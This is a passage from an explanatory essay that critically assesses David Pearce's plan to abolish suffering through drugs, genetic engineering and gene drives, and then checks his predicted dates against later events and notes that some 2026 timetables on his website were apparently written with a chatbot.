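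For people who are not ill, Pearce proposes drugs that act on both dopamine and serotonin. He wants dopamine for energy and drive, and serotonin for calm, patience and affection. Dopamine alone would be dangerous, he says, because too much of it contributes to psychosis. His model for the combination is MDMA (ecstasy), which releases a lot of serotonin and some dopamine. He admits that its effects are brief and that it may damage nerve endings.

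An experiment on healthy people gives some support to Pearce's account of serotonin. In 1998 Brian Knutson and colleagues gave 51 volunteers either paroxetine, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, or a placebo for four weeks. Paroxetine reduced hostility and other negative feelings without increasing positive ones. This is closer to Pearce's main aim of removing bad feelings than a burst of euphoria would be, but the drug did not remove them entirely.

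Pearce expects people to abuse drugs less if the reward is delayed. Nicotine takes effect about seven seconds after a puff, and he suggests that even crack cocaine would do far less harm if the rush came ten days late. Some evidence supports this. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews drugs that raise anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Squirrel monkeys will work for injections of anandamide itself, but not for a drug that slows its breakdown. The review gives slower onset as one of two possible explanations.

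In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce says the technical problems with drugs can be overcome, though he does not try to show how. He mainly objects that everyone would have to take them from birth for life, and he would rather people were born happy.

### Genes and the higher set-point

Pearce's genetic plan starts with the mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens and is central to reward and motivation. Pearce says it has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons and that this "clearly" isn't enough. He would add more and weaken the feedback from their own receptors and neighbouring cells that restrains them. He hopes for a "modest initial hundredfold" increase in the capacity for well-being, but he offers no calculation linking the number of cells to how good anyone feels.

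Pearce's human model is hyperthymia, a lasting temperament of high mood and energy without mania. He describes hyperthymic people as productive, responsive to events and always exceedingly happy, though happier at some times than others. He argues that if everyone had their genes, civilisation could function with people feeling only different degrees of bliss, and that people could later add extra copies of those genes.

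Hyperthymic people are a better precedent than the rat, because they hold down jobs and bring up families. But Pearce cites no study showing that they never suffer, and nobody has found a gene that reliably produces the temperament. Hagop Akiskal, the psychiatrist who did much to define it, listed overconfidence, boastfulness and meddling among its traits and saw it as related to bipolar disorder.

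Pearce is inconsistent about what should happen to the hedonic treadmill. In a reply to objections in the manifesto, he writes that it "will have been genetically dismantled for ever". In the talk, he keeps it but raises its set-point. He had already suggested this in the manifesto's first chapter, where he expects "homeostatic mechanisms" to keep people at far higher set-points. Keeping the treadmill is the more plausible plan, because if nothing brought mood back down, good news could leave someone elated indefinitely.

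The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows what raising the set-point is supposed to do.

| Experience | Now | After adding 20 | Squeezed between 0 and +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothache | −6 | +14 | +2 |
| Routine work | 0 | +20 | +5 |
| Listening to Beethoven | +5 | +25 | +7.5 |
| Listening to Mozart | +7 | +27 | +8.5 |

Like the shift of 11 points in the earlier example, adding 20 preserves every difference and leaves nothing below zero.

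The last column shows what happens if a brain cannot feel anything better than +10. The old range from −10 to +10 then has to fit between 0 and +10, so each new value is (old value + 10) ÷ 2 and every difference halves. A brain that could detect any difference, however small, would still make the same choices, but a real brain would confuse similar options more often. To avoid this, Pearce's enlarged reward system would have to let people feel much better than they can now.

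### More dopamine may mean more wanting

Pearce warns that dopamine is not a "magic 'pleasure molecule'", but his plan still starts with multiplying the cells that release it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's distinction between wanting a reward and liking it suggests this could be a mistake. They measure liking by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When the two researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves but still licked their lips when sugar was put in their mouths.

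A 2003 experiment by Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues comes close to testing Pearce's first step. They studied mice with a genetic change that left about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the spaces between their brain cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses, but they showed no more liking for its taste. If people responded in the same way, extra dopamine would make them pursue things harder without enjoying them more, which is close to the restlessness that Pearce wants to cure.

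The evidence from humans is more mixed. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks its action, and a placebo, in separate sessions. The participants enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second, so dopamine may contribute to some kinds of human pleasure.

Pearce's plan also includes strengthening the brain's opioid signals, and the animal evidence for this is more encouraging. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge found that injecting an opioid into a tiny area of the nucleus accumbens made rats like sugar more. That area lies in the part Pearce targets. But the brain adapts to opioid drugs, which is why users need larger doses, and Pearce does not show that it wouldn't adapt to a genetic change in the same way.

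### Would anyone go to the dentist?

Someone whose toothache takes them from +20 to +14 still has a reason to see a dentist, even if an hour in the chair feels like +12, because treatment would get them back to +20. But a painful toothache makes it hard to think about anything else, so nobody has to work out that treatment is worthwhile. Martin's *Happiness Becomes You*, a student essay on Pearce's website, points out that a painless warning would make responding to an injury a choice rather than an impulse. People often put off such choices, and many leave high blood pressure untreated because it doesn't hurt.

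In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six children, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had no such warning. The children had mutations in *SCN9A*, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. They could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but they had never felt pain. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly when they were small, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The research had started with a boy who performed in the street by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms. He died after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

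Pearce accepts that people need some warning of injury, but he argues that the warning doesn't have to hurt, since robots can avoid damage and presumably feel nothing. He suggests either using artificial sensors or rerouting injury-sensing nerves to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried something like the first option. Leprosy had taken away the feeling in his patients' hands, so his team made gloves with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light. The patients ignored the warnings. When the team switched to electric shocks on parts of the body that could still feel, patients turned the system off whenever it got in their way. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt and that the patient must not be able to switch it off.

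Rerouting the nerves might work better, because a drop in pleasure would itself be unwelcome and the person could not switch it off. Spinal reflexes also pull a hand away from a hot stove before the person feels pain, so Pearce need not replace them. It would be harder to make someone rest a sprained ankle for weeks when walking on it still feels wonderful. Nobody has yet bred an animal that protects itself in this way.

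### Jo Cameron

One woman seems to come close to what Pearce wants. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient in Scotland who needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that is usually very painful. Smithsonian Magazine identified her as Jo Cameron. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her flesh, and she had broken her wrist without pain. At 70 she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She was cheerful and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Unlike the wireheads Pearce describes, who would not raise children, she brought up two.

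Two differences in Cameron's DNA affect FAAH, the enzyme that breaks down anandamide. One is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active, and the other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters near the FAAH gene. Habib and colleagues found 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood than in the blood of four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, feels less pain than most people but more than she does.

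Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, then studied how the deletion works. When they made the same deletion in one of the two copies of that DNA in laboratory-grown human cells, the activity of the *FAAH* gene fell by about half. This is good evidence that the deletion affects the enzyme, but weaker evidence about why Cameron is cheerful. In her skin cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in cells from four other women, and 348 were less than half as active. Some of those differences may have nothing to do with the deletion, and skin cells may be a poor guide to what happens in her brain.

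Feeling so little pain has also had drawbacks for Cameron. Her hip had badly deteriorated before surgeons replaced it, yet she said it had not hurt. Forbes' *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* (2023) reports that she broke her arm as a child and did not know until her mother saw it hanging strangely. She also has memory lapses and often forgets words mid-sentence.

Cameron is only one person, so her case is limited evidence. Doctors noticed her because she felt no pain after surgery, and her happiness could have causes other than her mutations, since many people without them are cheerful and calm. Her score of zero on a depression questionnaire means she reported none of the listed symptoms over the previous two weeks. Pearce's goal would require that she never be disappointed or bored, which the score does not show.

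### Drugs that copy the mutation

Drug companies had been trying to block FAAH for years before anyone described Cameron. If raising anandamide were enough to produce her temperament, their drugs should at least improve people's mood. Couttas and colleagues report that 10 days on one such drug, PF-04457845, raised anandamide in healthy volunteers' blood about tenfold, far more than the 70 per cent increase seen in Cameron. The volunteers reacted less strongly to stress, but their ordinary mood and anxiety did not change.

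Trials in patients have been disappointing too. PF-04457845 failed to relieve the pain of knee arthritis. Another drug, JNJ-42165279, did not help people with depression. In one analysis, scores on a standard scale fell by 6.5 points on the drug and 6.1 on placebo. *The efficacy of elevating anandamide via inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase* (Mayo, Gauffin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 100 people with post-traumatic stress disorder received JNJ-42165279 or a placebo alongside online therapy. The drug raised anandamide but did not improve trauma symptoms, anxiety or depression more than placebo did.

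These results make it unlikely that an adult can get Cameron's temperament just by taking a drug that raises anandamide. But she has had her mutations since conception, and they may have shaped her brain as it developed. The deletion may also act through other genes. So the trials do not rule out a genetic route, but they did not provide what would have been the easiest evidence for it.

Another FAAH-blocking drug, BIA 10-2474, killed a healthy volunteer in France in January 2016. Eighty-four people had already taken it without apparent harm, some in single doses of up to 100 milligrams. The next group took 50 milligrams a day, and after five days one man was dying and four others were in hospital with neurological symptoms. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators concluded that the drug had harmed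 the volunteers by acting on something other than FAAH. It adds that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm.

The death and injuries are therefore weak evidence against blocking FAAH, but they matter for a plan to treat people who are not ill. In his reply to an objection about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Pearce admits that scientists will "probably" make other grave errors, and he wants them to test treatments in laboratories and clinics first. The French volunteers, however, were harmed in a clinical trial. Germline editing changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos, and descendants inherit the changes, so a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take part.

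### Pain is easier than mood

Researchers know much more about how to block pain than about how to keep people happy. A fault in one gene, *SCN9A*, can abolish pain completely, which made the sodium channel it encodes a clear target for drug companies. They have had more success with a related channel. In January 2025 American regulators approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller that blocks this second channel, for moderate to severe short-term pain. In trials after abdominal and foot surgery, it worked better than a placebo but no better than a standard opioid combined with paracetamol. It did less well with lasting pain. In a sciatica trial, pain fell by almost the same amount on the drug and on placebo, about 2 points out of 10. In August 2025 its maker, Vertex, reported that a successor drug had failed in a trial after foot surgery.

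Nobody has found a comparable switch for mood. The genome searches described earlier found that many genes each have a tiny effect on well-being, so there is no obvious single gene to edit. Recent drugs help some people with depression but are far from abolishing it. In June 2025 Compass Pathways reported that one dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, had lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than placebo after six weeks. Three months earlier, Johnson & Johnson had given up late-stage trials of aticaprant, which blocks an opioid receptor linked to unpleasant feelings, because the drug did not work well enough.

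## Extending the plan to animals, and the dates Pearce gave

Pearce includes animals because he thinks other species experience most of the world's suffering. He argues in the manifesto that pain does not depend on language. The brain regions and chemicals behind it, such as opioids and substance P, are much the same across vertebrates and existed long before humans. In *The Abolitionist Project* he concludes that people should care as much about the abuse of a pig as that of a toddler. He even allows that a species with more pain cells than humans, and denser connections between them, might suffer more.

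The argument is strong for mammals and weaker for animals less closely related to them. Shared chemicals are not enough, since plants also make serotonin. In 2016 the neuroscientist Brian Key argued that fish feel no pain because they lack a cortex, though many of his colleagues replied that other brain structures could serve the same function. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, found strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates.

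In posts on HedWeb (2026), Pearce describes *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, as a conscious being that loves morphine. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil holds about 440 billion billion nematodes, the group that includes this worm. If Pearce is right about them, ending suffering in every vertebrate would still leave out nearly all the animals that suffer.

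### From the farm to the ocean

The first step is cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising or killing an animal. Pearce expects that once people prefer the taste of cultured meat, they will find the arguments against slaughter much more convincing. He thinks this would greatly reduce suffering even if all his other predictions failed.

Pearce extends the plan to wild animals. In the manifesto, herbivores graze in managed reserves, long-acting contraceptives keep their numbers down, and people stop breeding carnivores. He compares big cats to Nazi storm-troopers, saying that neither is to blame for what they are, but that this is no reason to let them carry on. Gizmodo's *The Radical Plan to Eliminate Earth's Predatory Species* reports that he would eliminate some predators and reprogram others. In BLTC's *Compassionate Biology*, a 2016 paper, he would let carnivores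 survive if they were fed cultured meat or had their genes altered.

In the 2007 talk, Pearce adds rewriting the genomes of vertebrates to the plan and leaves the oceans until last. He says faster computers and tiny robots will make redesigning marine ecosystems "computationally feasible but challenging" within a few decades and eventually trivial. But ecologists would also need to know what the animals eat, how they breed and how changing one species would affect the rest of the ecosystem.

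Contraception is the most realistic of these proposals. Since 2000, reserve managers in South Africa have darted elephants with a contraceptive vaccine. But each female needs repeated doses, and darting can't cover whole populations of small animals such as mice or herring. Pearce says that such care would once have cost too much even for large animals in wildlife parks, but he changed his mind because of gene drives.

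### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally has two copies of each chromosome and passes on one of them, so each offspring has a one in two chance of inheriting a gene that sits on only one copy. A gene drive raises that chance to nearly one. The Royal Society of Biology's *Accelerating Evolution* explains how the CRISPR version copies itself:

1. Researchers insert a package into one chromosome. It contains the gene they want to spread and the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.
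2. CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place.
3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the intact chromosome, package included.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the package, so almost all the offspring inherit it, and the same thing happens in them.

Suppose that copying never fails, animals mate at random and the package does no harm. If *q* is the share of chromosomes without the package, the share in the next generation is *q*², because an animal can pass on such a chromosome only if both of its own lack the package. If 1 per cent of chromosomes carry the package at the start, *q* is 0.99. After nine generations it is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.006, so more than 99 per cent of chromosomes carry the package. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at around 1 per cent.

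Pearce's example is *SCN9A*, the gene whose failure leaves the Pakistani children described earlier unable to feel pain. He would spread variants that make pain milder but keep it as a warning, rather than the mutation that abolishes it. He calls the result a "low pain" biosphere, which falls short of his aim of ending all bad feeling. He estimates that the change would take two or three years in a fast-breeding insect species, two or three decades in a small vertebrate and two or three centuries in elephants. The elephant estimate fits the calculation above, since nine elephant generations take a little over 200 years.

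Pearce's cost estimates are far less plausible. He estimates $10,000 or less per species and several hundred million dollars for the whole biosphere. At $10,000 each, $500 million would pay for 50,000 species, but biologists have described more than 70,000 vertebrate species and about 1.5 million animal species. The estimates also exclude most of the research costs. By 2016 the Gates Foundation had committed $75 million to Target Malaria, a project to develop gene drives for malaria mosquitoes, and the project had not released one by 2025.

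### Objections to intervening in nature

The essayist Brian Tomasik, who shares Pearce's concern for wild animals, raises some of the best objections. In *Will Gene Drives Reduce Wild-Animal Suffering*, on Reducing Suffering, he points out that the same gene can work differently in different species. People without a working *SCN9A* can live fairly normal lives, but mice without one die soon after birth, apparently because they fail to feed. Even when researchers crossed the mice with hardier strains and fed them by hand, only about 20 per cent survived.

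Pearce can reply that he proposes milder variants. But he admits that variants that reduce pain also seem to dull the sense of smell, which many animals need to find food and detect predators. He suggests first testing animals that carry the variant without the gene drive. This is a sensible experiment, but it would have to be repeated for each species.

Tomasik also doubts that changing one species does much good. He estimates that human-biting mosquitoes make up less than a millionth of the world's insects and similar small creatures, and that if they vanished, other insects would drink much of the nectar they left. Pearce's answer would be to alter many species, which multiplies the ecological risk. Peter Singer warned in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that large-scale attempts to change ecosystems would probably do more harm than good. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied in 2010 that this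 risk is a reason to wait until people know more, but gives no reason to think predation is good.

A working gene drive is hard to test cautiously. In 2018 Charleston Noble and colleagues, including Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who had helped to introduce CRISPR gene drives, modelled the escape of a few animals. They found that the drive would probably spread to most populations connected by migration. Pearce wants regulators to hold a "reversal" drive in reserve, but this would also take generations to spread, and it could not bring back a species that had died out in the meantime. He also warns that a terrorist could make mosquitoes whose every bite was lethal. This warning is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for tools so cheap that a single amateur could alter a species.

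Milder pain would also leave much of the harm in place. If a fish lays a million eggs in her lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average two of her offspring survive to breed and the rest die, mostly very young. A variant of *SCN9A* would not keep them from starving. Pearce would adjust mood and fertility as well, but each change could affect survival. He accepts that natural selection will eventually break a gene drive that harms its carriers, so people will have to replace it with new versions.

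Other critics object to humans controlling wild animals' lives. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities with a right to run their own lives. Oscar Horta replied in 2013 that sovereignty deserves respect when it protects a community's members, but most wild animals die soon after birth. Pearce similarly says that animals need looking after, as toddlers do. These replies are persuasive about saving a fawn from a fire, but less so about turning every predator into something else, because that puts the prey's interests above the predator's.

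Some people who work on gene drives or conservation support intervention. MIT Media Lab's *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* lists preventing animal suffering among the possible benefits. Rohwer (2020), in *Gene drives, species, and compassion for individuals in conservation biology*, argues that conservationists who object to killing animals ought to support research into genetic alternatives. The University of Edinburgh's *Gene drive* describes one alternative to shooting and poison, a drive studied in mice that would shrink pest populations by producing too many males. This is much more modest than Pearce's plan, and people have reasons other than his to want it.

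### Why Pearce expects it to happen

The third chapter of the manifesto lists seven trends that Pearce expects to lead to a world without suffering:

1. People go on using drugs to improve their mood, on a huge scale.
2. An informed minority learns to use them safely, buys them online and matches them to their own genes.
3. Society keeps funding genetic engineering and reproductive medicine.
4. Governments abandon the war on drugs.
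5. Doctors and drug companies treat more and more everyday discontent as illness.
6. Virtual reality grants people's wishes and still fails to make them happy.
7. Secularism and individualism prevail, and lifelong well-being becomes a human right.

Pearce imagines these trends reinforcing one another. Governments legalise drugs, license their manufacture and tax the profits. Voters then press for safer drugs that lift the mood of healthy people. Companies enlarge the market by inventing diagnoses such as "hypo-hedonic disorder", which might cover another 30 to 40 per cent of the population. Typical mood gradually improves, and parents later alter their children's genes to pass on the improvement. He concedes that a theocracy or a police state with compulsory blood tests could stop this, but considers both unlikely.

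The sequence makes it believable that people will want better moods, but it doesn't show that they will want to lose every bad one, and none of the seven trends gives anyone a reason to help animals. To extend the plan to animals, the 2007 talk relies on the "Principle of Weak Benevolence". Pearce says most shoppers will choose free-range eggs if they cost a penny more than battery eggs, but sales fall sharply if they cost 20 pence more. So if technology makes helping animals almost free, the little kindness people already have will be enough.

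Pearce gives no sales figures, but the idea that most people care a little about animals is reasonable. People sometimes support animal welfare more than their shopping suggests. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters backed a law requiring more space for hens, pigs and calves, which was likely to raise prices. But low cost may not be enough, because some people lose by the change or object to it on principle. Italy banned cultured meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, long before it was cheap enough to threaten many farmers. Someone who loves wild lions would feel that replacing them was a real loss, even if it cost nothing.

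### What parents can choose now

For humans, Pearce's main argument is that parents will soon choose their children's genes. He asks readers to imagine using a dial to choose a future child's hedonic set-point. He thinks most would pick a happy child, partly because happy children are more fun to raise. Over generations, these choices would replace natural selection. He says this "isn't a rigorous argument". He also says that if people stopped ageing, governments might have to restrict who could have children.

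The dial doesn't exist yet. What some parents can do is have several embryos tested during IVF and choose the one with the best polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. A standard formula gives the expected gain over picking an embryo at random, in standard deviations:

gain = *m* × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

Here *R*² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts, and *m* is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For five embryos, *m* is about 1.16. The formula halves *R*² because the variance of scores among siblings is half that among unrelated people.

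In 2016 Aysu Okbay and colleagues reported a score that predicted about 1 per cent of the differences in well-being. With that score, the gain is 1.16 × √0.005, or 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile of happiness to the 53rd. A score that predicted ten times as much of the differences would move that child to about the 60th. These figures are optimistic, because polygenic scores tend to predict less well within families and in people without European ancestry.

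Few parents could benefit from embryo selection anyway, since fewer than 3 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. No US federal law prevents embryo selection, and American companies already rank embryos by disease risk and sometimes by predicted intelligence. This suggests that parents will weigh happiness against other ambitions for their children.

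Germline editing could in principle do more, because parents would not be limited to the variants they already carry. In 2018 He Jiankui announced he had edited the genomes of twin girls in China, and a court later jailed him for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly permitted them. In 2025 Pearce said the reproductive revolution had "stalled". In his 2026 posts he quotes a *Nature* headline from that June announcing the first precise editing of human embryos, along with a warning that the technique is far from ready for the clinic.

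In the same posts, Pearce says that changing "a dozen or so genes" could make unpleasant experience trivial, though he admits the genetics is complicated. His list includes *SLC6A4*, *BDNF* and *COMT*, which researchers once thought strongly influenced depression. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 such genes, including these three, in samples of up to several hundred thousand people. As a group, the genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were.

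### The dates and their record

| Prediction | Year of text | Date given | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists map the human genome | 1995 | Within a few years | Correct |
| They find which gene combinations lower mood | 1995 | Several decades after the map | Not yet due |
| Cultured meat matches animal meat in taste and cost | 1995 | Within about a century | Not yet due |
| Cultured meat becomes tastier and potentially cheaper | 2007 | Within a few decades | Not yet due |
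| Governments end the war on drugs | 1995 | None | Partly true of cannabis |
| All suffering ends | 1995, introduction | Over the next thousand years or so | Cannot be scored |
| All suffering ends | 1995, first chapter | Well before 4000; feasible but unlikely by 3000 | Cannot be scored |
| Suffering becomes optional | 2007 | Over the next few centuries | Cannot be scored |
| Suffering continues | 2025 | For at least several more centuries | Cannot be scored |

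The 1995 text gives two conflicting dates for the end of suffering. A thousand years from 1995 is 2995, so the introduction forecasts what the first chapter calls unlikely. Pearce says elsewhere in the manifesto that his dates are rough, but in the first chapter he presents the date there as one of his few precise and potentially falsifiable predictions. The 2007 forecast is compatible with either date, because people could gain the power to end suffering centuries before they finished doing so.

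Pearce was right about the genome. Researchers published a draft in 2001 and declared the sequence finished in 2003, although they did not fill the last gaps until 2022. But many people expected this in 1995, so it is little evidence of his judgement on harder questions.

Cultured meat has reached the market but remains expensive. The first cultured beef burger, made in 2013, cost about €250,000. Singapore approved cultured chicken for sale in 2020, and the United States did so in 2023. In 2024 a Singapore butcher sold a product containing only 3 per cent cultured chicken for 60 Singapore dollars a kilogram, several times the price of ordinary chicken. Pearce conceded in 2025 that progress had been painfully slow, but he still expected cultured meat and other animal-free products to displace animal farming later this century.

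Drug policy has moved partly in Pearce's direction. Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018, and many American states now license and tax it, much as he described. Policy on other drugs has been less steady. Oregon decriminalised possession of small amounts of any drug in 2021, then made it a crime again in 2024. No government has sponsored mood-lifting drugs for healthy people, which his argument requires.

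Pearce now wonders whether AI could end suffering this century, since it might help researchers design the right combinations of genes. He fears this is utopian because the main obstacles are social and political. He is more hopeful in *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, where he says that AI could in principle bring a civilisation of superhappiness within reach "later this century and beyond".

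### Who wrote the 2026 timetables?

HedWeb also hosts two long texts from 2026 with more detailed schedules. One, an update of *The Abolitionist Project*, carries the byline Pearce (2026). The other, HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)* (2026), is presented as a successor manifesto and refers to Pearce in the third person.

A chatbot probably wrote much or all of both timetables. In one transcript on HedWeb, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a 2026 successor to Pearce's *Utopian Neuroscience*, and Claude writes it in twelve sections. Another, on HedWeb (2026), records a similar request for an update of his work on anaesthesia. Neither transcript covers the timetables, so this evidence is indirect. But the text with Pearce's byline also describes AI consciousness as deeply uncertain, whereas Pearce argued in 2025 that digital computers cannot have minds and repeated this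 in his 2026 posts. The timetables are therefore poor evidence of what he expects.

The bylined text has three stages:

- By 2035, doctors would widen access to psychedelic therapy, and parents could select embryos for predicted well-being.
- From 2035 to 2060, researchers would follow animals edited for better mood over two or three generations and begin regulated trials in human embryos.
- From 2060 to 2100 and beyond, they would test gene drives in contained environments and extend contraception to more wild species.

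The successor manifesto divides the work at 2040 and 2080 instead, and predicts that transforming wild nature will take centuries. Both texts extend the project to AI systems in case some can suffer, and call for research into how to tell whether they can.

Neither text is a reliable source of scientific facts. The bylined one says that in 2025 researchers were keeping animals edited for a much higher hedonic set-point, with no significant harm to their behaviour. This would be the best evidence yet for Pearce's plan, but the text names no species, laboratory or publication. It also cites a 2021 paper in *PNAS* by "Wren Green & colleagues" on Jo Cameron's mutation. Both the experiment and the paper are best treated as unconfirmed.
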